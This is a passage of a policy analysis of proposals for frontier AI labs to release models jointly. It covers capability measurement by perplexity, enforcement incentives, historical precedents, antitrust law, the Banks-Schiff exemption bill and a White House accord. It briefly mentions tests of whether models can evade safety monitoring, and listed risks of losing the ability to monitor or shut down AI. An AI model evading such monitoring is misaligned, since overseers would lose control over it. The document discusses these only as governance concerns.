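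Another of Amodei's proposals would restrict internal deployment, which a release date does not. Faisal describes it as a ban on using a new frontier model for AI research for a set number of days after training. In the earlier example, Ash's system made its research four times as fast while Ash waited for Cedar, so its lead grew from three standard months to twelve. If each lab had to wait 92 days after finishing its own system, Ash could start working at the higher speed on 1 June and Cedar on 1 September. Ash would still have three months at that speed before Cedar, so its lead would still grow to twelve. If the ban ended for both labs on 1 June, the lead would stay at three. Amodei wanted to allow time for safety work, and a separate wait for each lab is enough for that. To stop a lone lead from growing, the labs would need a common date for internal use as well as for sales.

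### Few parties, who want different rules

Three companies could probably agree on terms if they wanted to, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held talks with one another. But having few parties makes bargaining easier only if there is a deal they all prefer to no deal.

The four labs in the original example would disagree about the minimum number. If it is two, Birch launches on 1 April, as it would have anyway, and Ash loses its one-month head start. If it is three, Cedar gets the same advantage over Ash and Birch, and if it is four, Dogwood gets it over the other three. Commercially, each lab behind Ash does best if the number equals its own place in the queue, and Ash does best with no rule. Karpf suspects that a lab's policy proposals will suit that lab, and this suspicion has some force here even if everyone is sincere about safety.

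The labs might agree more easily if they negotiate early, before they know who will finish first. In autumn 2026 the lead changed hands several times, so each of the top three could reasonably expect to wait for the others on some releases and be waited for on others. An agreement covering the next six releases would be easier to accept than one covering a single release when it was already obvious who would finish first.

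China is the harder problem. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. The limit is looser for a joint release, since the American labs could keep improving their systems while they waited to sell them. But if they waited longer than the Chinese lag, the newest Chinese system would be as good as any American system on sale. Given the lag in early December, they could wait about three months.

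Counting a Chinese system towards the minimum would contradict at least one leading lab's stated policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls for stricter controls on chips and distillation so that the United States can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race with China would weaken safety on both sides, and that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. A joint release with a Chinese lab requires near-parity, which Anthropic wants to prevent. If American labs led by 18 months, they would have to either wait that long for a Chinese lab to catch up or release without one.

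Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The ranking does not include a joint release. That would probably be at least as hard as testing before release, because the two sides would have to accept each other's test results and also hold back a product until the other side was ready.

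### What to measure

Anyone who wants a capability limit has to say what to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs compare their models by perplexity. He published OpenAI's scores even though competitors would learn from them where the company stood.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

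log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the log-perplexity

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning.

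Small changes in a model's log-perplexity can accompany very large changes in what it can do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the mathematical model 47%, and the next stage would give it about 50%.

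Pachocki's measure has two advantages. A lab can't easily train a model to look good at prediction unless it is good at prediction, and the score is still meaningful for frontier models, while many benchmarks have become too easy. The second advantage is valuable because the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

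Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. The most persuasive evidence came from OpenAI's figures, which Kaplan set beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal gives the numbers:

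| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and much of the gain in capability between them came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. A cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

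A minimum-number rule based on loss would make the same mistakes in reverse. With a threshold of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would count towards the minimum and o3 would not. A regulator comparing GPT-4o with o3 would rate them as equal, although o3 can do far more. This error is worse for joint release than for pacing, because joint release relies on rival systems being strong enough to restrain each other, while a slightly misplaced cap still slows everyone down.

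A second difficulty, which affects joint release much more than pacing, is that labs' scores are not on the same scale. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, which competitors don't have. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Ash's and Birch's models predict a page equally well, and the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 80 for each. The score is the average per token, so if Ash's model splits the page into 100 tokens and Birch's into 80, Ash scores 0.8 and Birch scores a worse 1.0, which makes Birch look far behind.

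Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises problems with comparing perplexity between labs but thinks that comparisons within one lab's models matter most at first. The problems may not matter much for pacing, since each lab could agree not to go below a certain point on its own loss curve. A rule for simultaneous release can't work this way, because it requires judging whether different labs' models are equally capable. Labs could measure loss per character instead of per token, on a secret text held by an outside body, but if a lab's training data happened to resemble that text, the score would still overstate its model's ability.

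Loss also misses long periods of progress. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because the gains came from later stages of training. Training compute is no better a measure. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number as its threshold, so a release rule that copied it might leave out some of the strongest systems.

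Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score is closest to what a release rule needs. But how close the labs appear to be to each other already depends on which capability index is used, so they would argue over the choice of index if it affected their launch dates.

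The labs would also have opposite reasons to distort the test results, whereas under a pacing limit every lab wants to appear less capable than it is. Under a minimum-number rule, Ash wants its own system to score just below the threshold so that it can sell now. If that fails, Ash wants Cedar's system to score above the threshold so that the wait ends. Cedar may want to qualify or to keep Ash waiting, depending on how its own work is going. A tester would have to guard against scores that are too high as well as too low.

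### Checking and punishing

A release date is in one respect easier to enforce than a slowdown, because anyone can see whether a developer is selling its new system, while outsiders can't easily tell how fast its research is moving. Private previews for selected customers are harder to spot, but a large one would probably leak because many people would know about it.

Outsiders can't see whether a lab is ready to release its next system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These measurements would help to detect racing, but a lab could report all three honestly without revealing whether its next system was two weeks or six months from completion.

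Trade secrets also limit detailed checks. METR had unusually deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but in a joint release those developers are the ones who need to believe the result. Labs could accept a yes-or-no answer from an evaluator they all trusted, without seeing the evidence. But a wrong answer could cost Ash months of sales, and Ash would have no way to dispute it.

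Punishment is the least developed part of the 2026 proposals. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Without an outside penalty, a lab that breaks an agreement loses only the future benefits of that agreement. Suppose one lab, Ash, can earn an extra $1.5 billion by releasing three months early, and that each joint release is worth $300 million to Ash, mostly because it has more time to avoid an expensive accident. Ash then gains from keeping the agreement only if it expects more than five further joint releases, which would take over two and a half years at two releases a year.

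If Ash believes AI will be designing its own successors within a year, Ash expects at most two more rounds and would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Self-enforcing agreements are therefore weakest in the situation that most worries supporters of joint release, when one lab thinks its next system may decide the race permanently. For the same reason, Amodei's comparison with Cold War limits on missiles is only partly encouraging. A lab that cheats might win the race, whereas a country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little because it could still be destroyed in return.

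### The joint statement on cryptography

Two rival labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, acted together on timing on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, they disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Each lab also brought its own switch to newer, unaffected standards forward to the first half of 2027.

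Several things made this easier than agreeing to launch products together. Only two companies were involved, and neither had much to gain by publishing first except prestige. The companies also use the internet's cryptography, so careless publication by either could have harmed both. They also did not have to decide whose model was better. A mathematical weakness either exists or does not, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

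The two labs had also found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms independently, so a third lab may soon do the same, and an agreement between the first two wouldn't bind it. Because secrecy offers only limited protection, the labs have a reason to replace the weak algorithms quickly instead of relying on everyone to stay silent. They made no promise about when they would release the models that made the discoveries. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research, but they did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

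### Two older cases

The race to sequence the human genome ended in a joint announcement. An international public project began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, that promised to finish in three years, and the public project moved up its schedule. The two sides discussed working together in December 1999, but the talks failed because Celera demanded years of exclusive commercial rights to their combined data.

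Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, then hosted private meetings at his house in the spring of 2000 between Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project. They agreed to share the credit, and on 26 June 2000 both men stood beside President Clinton at the White House. John Sulston, who led the British part, later wrote that the organisers chose the date because Clinton and Tony Blair were both free that day. Each side had only a draft with gaps, and the public project did not complete its sequence until 2003.

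So the date was possible partly because nobody insisted on a strict measure of readiness. That does no harm when announcing a scientific achievement, but a lab that rushed out an unfinished AI system to meet a date could do a great deal of harm. The scientific papers were harder to coordinate. Celera and the public project had both planned to publish in *Science*, but the public project moved its paper to *Nature* after *Science* let Celera keep its data on its own website with restrictions. The two papers still appeared only a day apart, on 15 and 16 February 2001.

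The genome case also shows how hard it is to tell whether two results are independent. The public project posted its data online within a day, and Celera used that data to assemble its own sequence. In 2002 three leaders of the public project argued that Celera's result was not independent, and Celera's scientists disputed this. A regulator would face the same argument if Birch had trained partly on the outputs of Ash's system.

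Eight years later, software companies kept to a much stricter date. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A computer requesting an address attached a random number to its request and accepted the first reply with the same number. The number had only 65,536 possible values, and Kaminsky had found a way to keep guessing until a false reply matched. An attacker could then send people who typed their bank's name to a forged copy of its website.

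Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. They kept the flaw secret for more than three months, until Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released their repairs together on 8 July. Kaminsky wanted to wait another month before explaining the flaw, to give network operators time to install the repair, but the details leaked on 21 July. Apple did not release its repair until 31 July.

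Releasing the fixes simultaneously mattered because attackers could compare the old and new versions of one company's software, work out what it had fixed, and attack the other companies' customers. A company would also have gained almost nothing by releasing its fix early, so they all wanted a common date and only had to agree on which one. Ash, by contrast, would prefer to release first even if everyone else kept to the date.

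| | Genome, 2000–01 | Naming system, 2008 | Cryptography, 2026 | Joint release of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two sides | Dozens of suppliers, a few of them dominant | Two labs | Three or more, perhaps in two countries |
| Measure of readiness | Loose, since both had drafts | The repair works or doesn't | The weakness exists or doesn't | None agreed |
| Gain from going first | Prestige and some customers | Almost none | Mainly prestige | Months of sales, perhaps a lasting lead |
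| Cost of going first | A public quarrel | Danger to other suppliers' customers | Danger to everyone, including the lab itself | Small without a penalty |

As in all three cases, there are only a few serious contenders among the AI labs. As with the genome projects, the race is close and the competitors will listen to the same government. But the labs lack the incentives that kept the participants in the 2008 repair cooperating. Those incentives might exist for a narrower agreement. If Ash's new system can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, an early release endangers hospitals that use Birch's and Cedar's systems as well as Ash's own customers. The labs could agree to hold back that one ability until the software's makers had fixed the flaws, and then release it on the same day. They would need to agree on whether the repairs were ready, but not on whether their systems were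 equally capable.

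## How competition law treats an agreement on release dates

Even if the labs all kept to an agreed release date, they might be breaking the law. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, generally requires rival companies to decide separately what to sell and when. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent AI developers from agreeing to pause development. An agreement on release dates carries more legal risk because it directly restricts sales.

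### An agreed delay as a limit on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output usually fall into this group. They can also be crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to ten years.

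Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have produced the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so the labs' lawyers would care a great deal about which test applied.

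Suppose a million customers would have bought Ash's system in March for $30 a month. Because Ash has agreed to wait until June, those customers buy nothing or keep paying for older systems, and Ash gives up $90 million in sales. Birch and Cedar keep customers they would have lost, and have less reason to cut their prices in the meantime. This looks very much like an agreement to limit output, even though nobody has mentioned prices.

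Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that if several US companies coordinated a limited first release of their models, this could resemble an output restraint and might be illegal per se. A court might still apply the rule of reason, because judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without examining it closely. Judges also tolerate a restriction that is a necessary part of a larger, legitimate joint project. That would do little to help an agreement that only sets a common release date, since the labs can build and sell their systems without agreeing on a date.

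### Safety as a defence

The rule of reason would also help the labs less than its name suggests, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

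The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought competition too dangerous in a particular industry had to ask Congress for an exception.

The safety argument for a joint release is very similar. Labs that race to release first will skimp on testing, so they should agree not to race. A judge following the reasoning of the engineers' case could accept this entire argument and still rule against the labs.

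Supporters could instead argue that a joint release protects competition. If Ash can't sign up all the hospitals and banks before June, Cedar survives as a competitor and customers have more choice later. The rule of reason does recognise this kind of benefit. But antitrust law normally lets a company win customers by finishing a better product first, and an agreement that removes this reward could weaken the incentive to build one. The labs would also have to explain why they needed to agree on a date when a ban on long exclusive contracts might keep customers free to switch.

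### The carmakers' uniform date

The American case closest to a common-date rule concerned pollution controls on cars. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment. The federal government had itself encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution, TIME reported.

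Part of the case was about a device that returned unburned gases from the crankcase to the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, and the companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. Fifteen states made the same allegation in their own suit the following year. In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), they accused the companies of agreeing to install pollution controls "only upon a uniform date determined by agreement". The states alleged that at least some manufacturers had been willing to fit the device in the 1962 model year.

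The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler argued that the suit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing criminal charges, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. The two sides settled the civil case in October 1969, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law. The settlement is good evidence of what the Justice Department considered illegal, but it doesn't bind judges in later cases.

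Its terms are unusually relevant to AI. The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints them in full. The terms banned agreements "to delay installation of Devices or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". They also banned the companies from exchanging confidential technical information or agreeing to limit publicity about their research. The companies could still share methods for testing the equipment and the results of tests on prototypes close to production. They could also make an otherwise forbidden agreement if the government consented in writing.

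The AI labs have a better motive than the one alleged in 1969. The carmakers were accused of delaying something that made their products cleaner, while the labs would be delaying products they considered dangerous. This difference is smaller if Ash's new system is also safer than the older one its customers would have to keep using, which it might be. The labs would also be restricting each other's dates in just the way the settlement prohibited, and their intentions would matter little if a court applied the per se rule.

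Plaintiffs in the private lawsuits that followed were less successful at showing harm. In a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded their case did not involve proof of any specific delay. The same difficulty has come up in the first lawsuit over AI pacing.

### European law

An agreement on release dates could break EU law as well as American law, because the labs also sell their systems in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. It applies to an agreement made in California if the companies carry it out in the EU. The European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

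In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. From 2009 to 2014 the two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings, where they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should be able to drive before a refill. According to the Commission, all three had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required and agreed not to compete by using it. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

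The carmakers' case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets. Labs planning a joint release could not defend a common date by arguing that their older systems met every legal requirement, because the carmakers' agreement was illegal whether or not their vehicles met emission limits. The labs could still do a lot of technical work together. The Commission told the carmakers that it did not object to some of their cooperation, such as standardising the AdBlue filler neck and setting quality standards for the fluid. Common formats for safety tests would be a reasonable equivalent for the labs.

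European law does allow a defence that American courts would not consider in a per se case. Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets all of these conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- Competition remains in a substantial part of the market.

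A joint release might satisfy the first two conditions if the labs could prove that it made AI safer for the people who use it. The third is harder to meet, because each lab could test its own system for longer without waiting for a competitor. The fourth could be a problem if the agreement covered every leading developer, though they would still compete on price and quality after the launch. No European court has ruled on whether the defence could cover such an agreement.

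### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs want an injunction to end the alleged agreement, and triple damages, which US antitrust law allows private plaintiffs to claim. They are suing on behalf of a larger class of customers, and the people who might have lost out are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

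The plaintiffs' case relies on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They have no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and they do not say the companies' safety worries are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The plaintiffs treat the two statements together as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

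Altman may have meant that existing law already allows the cooperation OpenAI had in mind. That could be right for sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, but it is much more doubtful for an agreement about when to sell a product.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. Companies can say they like the same idea without promising each other anything, and these companies had not settled how much to slow down or when to start. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence in an OpenAI executive's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but the three could have been discussing things that the law permits. Competitors may also jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in 1961 in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against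 truckers.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed customers. Four days after they sued, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models at lower prices. The plaintiffs could argue that even better models would have come out without an agreement, but it would be hard to say which ones or how much customers would have paid for them.

No court had ruled on the claims when AP reported on the suit on 21 September. Whatever the outcome, a similar case against a joint release would be much easier to bring, because there would be a written agreement and a date, and customers could point to a specific finished system that Ash had withheld for three months. If ten million subscribers would each have got $5 a month more value from it, their loss would be $150 million, and triple damages would come to $450 million. A court might calculate the loss differently, but it would at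 least have something to measure. Each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount, so Cedar could have to pay for losses caused by Ash's delay.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

Congress could remove most of this risk in the United States by passing an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make an agreement that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced a bill to create one on 23 July 2026, before the September calls for pacing. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the bill went to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

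The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help one another with listed security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks. The second part would cover an agreement on release dates, provided that the danger is on the list:

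- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
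- weak security that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state

Before starting an agreed delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval, which makes the bill less strict than the carmakers' settlement. But if they were sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. No more than an insubstantial part of the agreement could serve any other purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall.

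An agreement to hold back a system's hacking ability until hospitals had repaired their software would probably qualify. A full joint release would have more trouble qualifying, because one of its main aims is to keep any single company from having the strongest AI, and the list does not include concentration of power. The labs could argue that rival systems help people stay in control of AI, which is on the list. But if Cedar's managers had written to one another about the customers they would gain while Ash waited, the labs would struggle to prove an exclusive purpose.

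The Justice Department might also object that waiting was dangerous, because spies could steal Ash's finished system or Ash could use it to speed up its own research. A delay meant to let a Chinese developer catch up would be especially hard to defend under a bill that treats Chinese access to American AI as a threat.

The exemption would cover federal and state antitrust law but not European law. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) adds that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

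### Exemption, guidance or neither

Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that the largest AI companies would use it to protect themselves. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The following month, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", a business term for making an established company harder to compete with (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

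Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without one. Their suspicion has some precedent in the 1980s, when makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters who voted to keep plastic tubing out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association was a respected private body and they had raised safety concerns. If leading AI labs wrote the definition of a qualifying system, they could exclude a new competitor in much the same way.

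Supporters of an exemption reply that fear of antitrust law already prevents useful work. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has been cautious even about discussing how to identify Chinese distillation of their models. The article's writers helped develop the idea behind the Banks-Schiff bill, so they are not neutral. They point to a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the next year.

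Many people would prefer guidance from the two agencies, which withdrew their general advice on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours, which would describe AI safety work that they would not challenge. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University recommended that they ordinarily judge coordination on standards and safety testing under the rule of reason. State attorneys general opposed fixed safe harbours for sharing information and wanted each arrangement reviewed in full, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

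In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities need special protection. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts oppose an exemption but see some value in guidance. One thinks the labs' incentives are so poor that governments should regulate frontier AI directly. Another fears that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and cites the engineers' case as a reason agencies may not be allowed to accept less competition in exchange for more safety.

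That last objection is serious for guidance on joint release. Agencies can explain how they will apply the law, but they can't change it or stop private lawsuits. A favorable statement from the Justice Department would not have prevented four consumers from suing over pacing. Guidance seems enough for sharing test results, which the law probably allows already. But the law probably doesn't allow labs to agree on a release date, so they would need Congress to change it.

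### Routes that already exist

A lab could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the antitrust division would say whether it currently intended to sue. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) reports that the division announced in July that it was restarting these reviews. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Reviews often take months, although in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. A favourable letter does not bind judges, states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

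Labs could also register a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A court would then have to use the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses rather than three times that amount. These protections might suit a shared testing programme, but the law excludes most agreements that restrict how members sell their own products, so it would not protect an agreement on release dates. A standards organisation could define safety tests for the whole industry, and each lab could decide for itself when to release a system that had passed.

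The Defense Production Act provides the strongest existing protection by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It could conceivably do the same for AI with dangerous military uses, but an administration that describes the labs' request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to sponsor an agreement.

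### The three forms compared

The legal risk depends less on how cautious the labs are than on whether they restrict one another's sales.

| Form of joint release | What competitors agree on | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Common-date rule | Nobody sells before the date | High risk of per se illegality |
| Minimum-number rule | Nobody sells until enough rivals are ready | At least as high, because the delay has no fixed end |
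| Cross-checking with separate release dates | How to test one another's systems | Probably the rule of reason |
| Cross-checking with a shared date | Testing and timing | The date remains risky unless the tests require it |

A minimum-number rule looks particularly bad because it gives a slower company control over when faster ones can sell. The labs would also have to tell each other about progress on their unreleased products to know when the wait would end. An independent body could collect this information and announce only that enough systems were ready. The labs would then share fewer secrets, but they would still have agreed not to sell until that point.

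Cross-checking has the best chance under competition law because the labs would be doing something useful together that none could do alone. If Birch needed three weeks to test Ash's system, a three-week delay would be part of that work, but waiting another two months for Cedar would not. The labs would still have to avoid sharing prices and business plans, which they could do by sending test results through an outside evaluator.

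Labs might try to avoid the problem by not making an agreement. Ash could announce that it would wait for two comparable systems, and Birch and Cedar could each adopt the same policy. US law generally allows a company to choose its own release date, even after watching its competitors. But in the earlier example, waiting would cost Ash $30 million a month, which would make little commercial sense unless Ash expected the others to wait too. Courts treat conduct as evidence of an agreement if it would be against a company's interests without one.

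### When a government orders the date

If Congress required every developer to wait until a certain date to release, the developers would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with one another, and section 1 would no longer be much of an obstacle. They could ask for such a law together, because joint lobbying is legal.

Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, although the companies argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved. The government also took the carmakers to court after urging them to cooperate. If a White House official invited the labs to choose a release date, they would want a statute that authorised the agreement. Airlines have such a statute, which allows the Department of Transportation to give international alliances immunity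 to coordinate their schedules and share revenue, after considering the effect on competition and the public interest (Kallay, 2025).

European law has a comparable exception, but it applies only when legislation leaves companies no freedom to decide for themselves. An American law that merely permitted a common date would not protect the labs in Europe.

A government order would also replace one set of legal risks with another. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies could challenge restrictions on releasing AI under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, under the Fourteenth Amendment, or under the rules that govern federal agencies. The labs would be the likely defendants under a voluntary agreement, but Ash could sue the government over an order that delayed its finished product and cost it three months of sales.

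## Who could set and enforce a release rule

A law could make a joint release legal, but somebody would still have to run it. Under any form of the rule, the enforcer has six tasks:

- decide which developers and systems the rule covers
- check that each system is capable enough to count and independent of the others
- set the date on which the wait ends
- see how developers use finished systems internally in the meantime
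- punish a developer that releases early
- deal with developers the rule does not bind, such as those in other countries

In late 2026 several bodies could do parts of the second and fourth tasks, but none had the power to make one AI company wait for another.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of five AI developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

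The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as complete.

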